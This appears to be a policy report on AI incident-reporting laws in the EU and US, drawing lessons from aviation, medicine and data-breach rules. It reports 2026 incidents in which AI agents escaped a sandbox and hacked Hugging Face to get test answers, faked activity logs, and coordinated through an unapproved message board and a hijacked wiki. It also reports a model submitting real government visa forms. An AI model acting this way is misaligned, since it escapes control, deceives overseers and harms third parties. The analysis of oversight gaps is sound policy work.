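Removing names would also protect people less in AI than in aviation. If NASA deletes the airline and flight number from a report about a missed altitude, thousands of flights could still fit the description. But there are so few frontier developers that if an engineer reported that an unreleased AI agent for office work had found and used a supplier's password, rivals could probably guess which company it was, and the company could guess which engineer. An AI version would have to depend more on a legal ban on retaliation, and perhaps wait and combine several reports before publishing anything.

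### How much medicine misses

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can measure under-reporting, because they can compare incident reports with patients' medical records. The inspector general of the US health department did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors had already reviewed the records of a sample of older and disabled patients discharged in October 2008 for harm caused by their care. The inspector general's staff then asked the hospitals about these events and found that the hospitals' own systems had recorded about 14% of them. Hospital staff often hadn't realised that they were supposed to report the event.

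Most drug side effects also go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

Under-reporting makes trends hard to interpret. If a hospital harms 700 patients a year and staff report 14% of the cases, it receives about 100 reports. If training raises the reporting rate to 21%, it receives about 150, even though it harms the same number of patients. A health ministry that punished hospitals for rising numbers would be punishing this one for training its staff to report.

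Other systems do far better. One study estimated that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike is easy to recognise, and pilots, mechanics, controllers and others can notice one. At least ten other sources of reports also supplement the main database. By contrast, a patient harmed by the wrong dose may just seem to be getting sicker. Many AI incidents are probably hard to recognise in the same way, since a customer may never notice that an agent read a file it shouldn't have.

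Requiring reports by law helps to some extent. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But that figure doesn't show what share of incidents the manufacturers report.

### Data breaches: from California to the 72-hour rule

California passed its data-breach law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A company that lost residents' unencrypted personal data had to tell those residents "without unreasonable delay". The law set no fixed deadline and at first didn't require a report to any authority. Its drafters mainly wanted victims to be able to protect themselves, for instance by watching their bank accounts.

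The law spread after criminals posing as legitimate businesses bought personal data from the broker ChoicePoint. In February 2005 the company notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. People elsewhere demanded the same treatment, and ChoicePoint then notified about 110,000 more people across the country. More than 30 states had a breach law by the end of 2006, and all 50 did by 2018.

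Many states also copied California's exemption for encrypted data, which companies could claim even when a thief had stolen the key too and could read the data. Kesari (2023), whose research Wei and Heim summarise, found that companies did leave such breaches unreported. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. California did not close it until 2017.

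*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, is the best-known test of whether these laws worked. US states adopted them at different times, so the researchers could use identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in states that hadn't. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

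The effect is fairly small. The researchers estimated that at most 35% of known identity theft came from corporate breaches, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2% of the total (0.35 × 6.1%). The estimate is also sensitive to the data used, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of complaints, put the average reduction at just under 2% rather than 6.1%.

The true effect may be larger. A letter about a breach may prompt someone to check their accounts, find a theft and complain, so a law can raise the number of complaints even as it reduces theft. National companies may also have notified customers in every state once some states required it, as ChoicePoint did, which would shrink the measured difference between states with and without breach laws. But states may have passed these laws alongside other measures against identity theft, in which case the study could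 overstate the laws' effect.

Breach reporting may help more when companies must tell an authority as well as the victims. Kesari found that a duty to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest this duty may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, breach reporting works partly by threatening companies, which is the opposite of how ASRS works.

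Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, a company must notify its national data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If it doesn't have all the details by then, it can send them in stages. It has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

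A short deadline, a low threshold and large fines together led companies to report too much. In September 2018 a deputy commissioner at Britain's data regulator said it was getting about 500 calls a week reporting breaches, and that roughly a third didn't meet the threshold. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches. Other laws, including New York's law on AI incidents, have also adopted the 72-hour deadline. A government planning to copy it should first estimate how many reports its officials could read in the first week.

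### A deadline without a definition

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, after attacks such as the one on the Colonial fuel pipeline. The act requires companies in essential industries to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents the law covers.

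CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and many of the comments asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer match with other federal rules. The last request was reasonable, because 22 federal agencies ran at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, according to a 2023 count cited by Wei and Heim.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and a shutdown of its parent department caused further delay (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). More than four and a half years after the act passed, only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

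Britain's offshore industry had a similar wait for its regulations in the 1970s. A country that copied the American act word for word would have a 72-hour deadline but no list of incidents it applied to. It would do better to put a short list of reportable events in the statute and let the regulator add to it. The list would contain some mistakes, but companies would start reporting.

Vague definitions also cause trouble after a law takes effect. When American rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

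### A review board that lost its members

President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021. It brought together officials and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks and recommend improvements. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters compared its job to that of the NTSB. The board could not compel companies to give evidence.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed everyone on the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissal memo, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025),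 ended all current memberships and invited the members to reapply. It did not dissolve the board, although people often say it did.

This made little difference to the Salt Typhoon investigation. One dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected any new members to have to start from scratch.

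The NTSB has a firmer legal basis because Congress created it by statute. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would also create a board for AI by statute, with subpoena power and five members confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. A president couldn't abolish such a board by memo, but could leave it unable to investigate by not nominating any members.

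## Which AI incidents must be reported in the EU and the US, to whom and how fast?

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious AI incident. California gives them 15 days, and the EU gives them between 2 and 15 days depending on the harm. What each law counts as an incident matters more than its deadline. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and no one is hurt, a developer that has signed the EU code of practice must report the theft. None of the three states requires a report, and neither does any federal AI law, though a listed company may have to tell its investors.

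The duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The other two are already in force.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident, including theft of weights | Critical safety incident | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
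| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | As in California | As in California |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Contents | Chain of events, harm, root causes, corrective measures | Date, short description, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | As in California | Broadly as in California |
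| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | The department decides what to share with other public bodies | Broadly as in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's |

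### The states' four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

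According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, New York's definition is identical to SB 53's. Illinois follows the same model. Gluck's paraphrase of the loss-of-control item also mentions loss of property, which SB 53 does not.

Thefts of weights and losses of control count only if they injure or kill someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk can count even if nobody is hurt, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent attacked a power company on its own and caused $2 billion of damage, its developer would have to report the attack. If the damage were $400 million and nobody was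 hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Under the EU code, either attack could require a report within two days.

Deception is the only item on the list that covers near misses, and it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose an agent fixing ordinary company software switches off the logging that records its own actions. The developer has to decide whether this was deception or a clumsy repair, and whether it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer that decides it was only a clumsy repair doesn't have to report anything, and outsiders may never learn that the case was in doubt. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the think tank GovAI has recommended that reporting rules cover near misses more generally.

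The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves took a model that could help them make a nerve agent, people might be in immediate danger. But the theft wouldn't qualify until someone was hurt, so SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to warn anyone before then.

The developer of Heron, the hypothetical office agent that used a stored password to copy a supplier's files, wouldn't have to report the incident to the AI authorities in any of the three states. Heron injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion of damage and didn't deceive its developer. Ordinary data-breach laws might still require the supplier to notify the people whose personal records Heron copied.

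### When the clock starts and who reads the report

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A lawyer could argue that a company hasn't discovered an incident until its investigation is complete. New York closes most of this gap by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that had strong evidence on Monday but waited to report until it finished its investigation on Friday would be late in New York.

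None of these deadlines starts at the incident itself, so a developer with poor monitoring can take months to notice a problem and still report it on time. Hoefer recounts that in 2026 Anthropic took from July until late September to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

California's form asks for only four things, and developers may amend their reports later. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's Department of Financial Services has wider discretion over sharing, and must consider sending reports to the attorney general. In Illinois, developers must send their reports directly to both the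 attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. American pilots, by contrast, report to NASA because it can't punish them.

Any frontier developer in California must report incidents, but SB 53 allows fines only against large developers. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations would break the law by not reporting an incident, but the act provides no fine for it. For models below the threshold, which may include some very capable ones, California only encourages reports.

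### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act is short on this subject. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
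- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice sets the deadlines and adds cybersecurity breaches:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
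| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

A developer gets twice as long to report a death as a stolen model, probably because the drafters set shorter deadlines where a quick warning could still prevent harm. A stolen model can do damage for years, and a failing power grid can cut off power to hospitals.

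The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. Developers must also tell customers and users how to report incidents to them. This should help, since someone harmed by an AI product may not know which company trained the model inside it.

The first report can leave out some of the analysis. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then, the developer should have told the AI Office the chain of events, the root causes, any related patterns it found while monitoring the model, and the corrective measures it took or recommends. These patterns can include near misses, so the Office may learn about some of them, but only after an actual incident. The developer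 must keep its records for at least five years.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for developers to report the information the code requires. Its September 2025 draft template was for the separate reporting duty in Article 73, which is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55.

Article 73 applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, generally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If another company built recruitment software on top of Heron, that company would report under Article 73, while Heron's developer would report to the AI Office under Article 55.

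Article 73 was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in another chapter and was not itself postponed, but it has almost nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The postponement does not affect Article 55.

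### A theft on 1 March 2027

Suppose a large Californian developer sells a frontier model in the EU, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an outsider has copied the model's weights. The thief took no personal data, and nobody has been hurt.

| Rule | Is a report due? | To whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | AI Office | Saturday 6 March |
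| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | – | – |
| US securities rules, if the developer is listed | Only if the theft is material to investors | Investors, through a public filing | Friday 5 March, if the company decides on Monday that the theft is material |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Yes | Commerce Department | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |

EU law usually moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day. That rule may not apply to the code, which isn't legislation, so the developer would be safer filing by Saturday. If the developer resolved the incident on 30 June, it would have had to send the AI Office four updates by then, and its final report would be due by 29 August.

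A developer that hadn't signed the code, such as Meta, would have a less certain duty to report a theft of model weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention stolen weights, so the company could argue that a theft without further harm doesn't count. The AI Office might reply that the theft had seriously harmed the developer's property, but that is a strained reading of a rule meant mainly to protect other people. Even if the Office won, the company would have to report "without undue delay", not within five days. The duty would also be less clear if the model had never been on the EU market, although thieves may have the most to gain from an unreleased model.

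The answer in the three states would change if the thieves later hurt someone. Suppose the developer learns on Monday 5 April that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital and injured a patient. If the injury resulted from the theft, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday 8 April and to California by Tuesday 20 April. If the attack still threatened lives, it would have to alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday 6 April. California could learn of the theft about seven weeks after the developer did, and more than six weeks after the AI Office.

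If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server after tricking the company's monitoring software, that would probably be deception of the kind the state laws cover, even if nobody had been hurt. Reports would be due in New York and Illinois by Thursday 4 March and in California by Tuesday 16 March. The three states are therefore much more likely to hear about a model that escapes than about one that a foreign government steals, even if the same weights end up in the same hands.

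The securities rule comes from an older body of law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The rule would apply to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and to Anthropic once it completed the public offering it filed for in October 2026. But the filing is meant to inform investors, so it wouldn't have to explain what a criminal could do with the stolen model. A private company wouldn't have to file one at all.

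### The FRONTIER Act's wider definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a report on the theft because it drops the injury requirement. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, as a critical safety incident. The bill keeps the states' approach to catastrophic harm and deception. It would also replace the state reporting rules, so its definition would become the main American one.

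The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and contain much the same information as in California, plus anything the Under Secretary required by regulation. Only officials with a specific need to know could see it, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and those who did could sue developers that broke the rules. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation, so reporting the theft ten days late could cost about $10 million.

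The wider definition has its own problem because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that spreads to outside servers would plainly qualify. Heron's weekend break-in might, and so might an agent that keeps working for a minute after someone tells it to stop. With a 72-hour limit and daily fines, cautious companies would probably report all three, just as many companies over-reported data breaches to Britain's regulator in 2018. The Under Secretary could help by publishing examples of what does and doesn't count.

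The bill was still far from becoming law in the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest action, and its sponsors have been revising it since. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, the Under Secretary would have had 180 days to set up the reporting channel, so it might not have been ready for a theft on 1 March.

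### What the federal government has asked for

As of September 2026, the US had no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model, according to Merken and Scarcella. A company that discovers something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the event also involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or occurs in an industry with its own reporting rules. Federal regulators can still act against deception. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a developer that advertised its model as secure while hiding known weaknesses.

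The executive branch has tried to fill the gap without a new law. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose any incident involving one of their models immediately and to repair the damage without delay. "Immediately" is stricter than any deadline in the state laws or the EU code, but the demand included no statutory definition of an incident or schedule of fines. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. The accord AI companies had signed with the president a few weeks earlier is also nonbinding.

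At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting channel. Michael is also the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Stan, the channel is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Michael can offer companies a secure way to report, but without a statute it is hard to see how he could fine a company that didn't use it.

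The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident", in which an agent significantly exceeds its operator's limits without being instructed to. The definition is narrower than the channel Michael is designing, because it excludes actions that are mainly the work of an attacker. For example, it isn't a control incident if an agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a web page. The theft on 1 March would be a control incident if the model copied itself out, but not if people stole the model, because it would then be the target rather than the source.

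The agencies ask for much more than California's four-item form. Hoefer lists the steps a developer should take after a control incident:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agent did, using logs that are hard to tamper with;
- analyse the root causes and write an after-action report;
- strengthen the controls before letting the system resume work.

The guidance also sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. All of the guidance is voluntary, but a developer that followed it would produce a record closer to the EU's final report than to anything the states require.

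Candid records of this kind also create a legal risk. They may show what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguard failed. Hoefer points out that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force discussed this problem on 12 November. Eastland reports that task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would be more willing to report. The officials said the existing standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. This account rests on one unnamed official's description of a private meeting.

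The recommendation was quite a change from October's threats, and probably a sensible one, given what pilots' reports have shown about penalties. But it is much weaker than the FAA's promise to pilots, who can read exactly which violations the waiver covers and how soon they must report. A recommendation to federal agencies also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by state attorneys general or customers. If a company expects most of its legal trouble to come from those lawsuits, 12 months of federal leniency won't do much to persuade it to report.

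At the same meeting, the task force considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organizations may notice an attack long before the model's developer does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from certain lawsuits over the cyberthreat information they share, but it was close to expiring when the task force met in November.

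## What did the 2026 incidents show about the reporting rules?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. California officials concluded that the state's reporting law didn't cover the attack. More incidents came to light over the next three months. The public learned of them from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. Because several places already had reporting laws, this suggested to Kara that the laws had important gaps.

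### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and when

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed a significant security breach and said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test of how good OpenAI's agents were at hacking, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents got out, went online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

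OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That was about two months before Hugging Face's announcement, although OpenAI didn't necessarily know then that its agents might attack anyone. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two staff members from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 agents found the board, 700 joined the attack, and agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

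OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. It is still unclear what the company knew and when.

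### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had expected this in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require serious harm, and the hack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. That left only deception by the model, which has three conditions.

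One condition for reporting is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

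The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition arguably met too. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Agents that can hack on their own are more dangerous than agents that can't, but most improvements in a model's abilities make it somewhat more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in that did limited harm fell far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition of catastrophe.

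A report is due only if all three conditions hold. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks they are 70%, 80% and 30% likely to hold, and treats them as independent. The lawyer would then put the chance that the company has to report at about 17% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3), even though two of the conditions probably hold.

The case that the first condition was met looks much stronger now than it did at the hearing. Faking activity logs is a fairly clear way of deceiving a developer, and it might help meet the third condition as well, since an agent that hides its actions is harder to stop. But METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, and by then the reporting deadline would also have passed. Even if OpenAI discovered the incident only on the day it announced it, a report would have been due by 5 August. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on whether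 an incident involved deception or signals a greater danger, which a government needs reports to find out.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for routine problems such as lost passwords and phishing emails, since a state AI office would learn little from most of them. But in this case OpenAI's own models did the hacking, and a law can cover attacks by a developer's models without covering every security problem at the company.

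Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a reporting threshold this high, a state that receives no reports can't tell whether companies are hiding incidents or have had none that meet it.

Some critics of SB 53 wanted to bring back SB 1047, an older, stricter bill that was vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called in August for California to amend the law and "expand safeguards". OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

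On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, with the Assembly speaker as a co-author. In *RTFB*, a commentary that supports the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) says the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, but still has technical problems to fix. To become law, the bill would need to pass both houses and get the governor's signature.

### Did EU law require one?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The code of practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, so its report was due by 26 July at the latest.

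Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This makes sense for most experiments, because a developer could hardly build a model if every early version had to meet the rules for a finished product. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. A lawyer could therefore argue that the duty to report had never begun.

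But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release no longer covered it, and its involvement might have been enough to require a report. If the test had included only the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the attack.

The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the company had tried to keep them in a sandbox, so the phrase would be hard to apply to their escape.

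Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes a broader view, arguing that the Act may cover models a company never releases. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, partly supports this view. It excludes a developer's own use of a model when that use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that helps run a public chatbot might therefore be covered. A model used only in hacking tests probably wouldn't be, though that could change if it escaped and attacked someone.

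The EU probably had a right to a report in this case, mainly because of Sol. OpenAI notified the authorities, so nobody had to test the point in court. The question is likely to come up again. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), and legal experts were already asking how far the EU's powers extend.

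It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

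### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer didn't intend) and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything.

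OpenAI then reported the incident to the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", so to judge whether OpenAI complied, outsiders would need to know both that date and when the company first learned of the incident.

It is also unclear which deadline applied. Taking over someone's neglected website might count as a cybersecurity breach, but perhaps not a serious one. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so the incident seems too minor for a regulator's attention if judged by damage alone.

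It was still worth knowing about, because agents had set up an unapproved way of talking to each other, and agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in much the same way that summer. A warning in the spring could have led OpenAI and other companies to look for such channels. But even a strict duty to report near misses wouldn't have produced that warning, because the developer hadn't noticed the channel.

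### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports 20 such submissions, one in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The department also said the model had never compromised its systems.

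Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, about four months after the first one. It contacted the State Department on 8 October and described the problem publicly the next day in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company considered the case much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier, and said the effects had been minimal. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

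None of the state laws would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the model doesn't seem to have deceived its developer, let alone in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The incident would probably count as a "control incident" under the federal guidance that came out a week later, but that guidance is voluntary.

Even so, the incident would matter to anyone reviewing a safety case, because developers often assume that an agent in a test will act only on the test materials. When a form was blocked, this agent found a way round it that led to a real government website. The same tendency could do far more damage if the blocked task were a bank transfer.

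### Four failures and the proposed repairs

A company may fail to notice an incident, or notice it and have no duty to report it. If it does report, it may say too little to be useful, and there may be nobody with the power to find out the rest. GovAI, as well as Arnold and Llerena, have proposed fixes for all of these failures.

| Failure | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Require periodic reports on models used internally |
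| Legal threshold | Cover near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Cover model theft and loss of control even without harm, and other events that reveal new risks |
| Content of reports | Specify which data developers must keep; require plans to fix failures | Let the regulator specify the details; accept a short notice first and a full report later |
| Investigation | Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Give authorities investigative powers and use outside auditors |

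GovAI also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which spare companies some penalties if they report promptly and honestly.

### Finding the incident

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which Claude models had attacked real targets or uploaded malicious software during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

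Finding four cases among 481 million transcripts is hard even with good tools. Suppose an automated monitor catches every real case but wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 100,000. Staff would have to read about 4,800 false alarms to find the four cases. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in a million, they would still have to read about 480.

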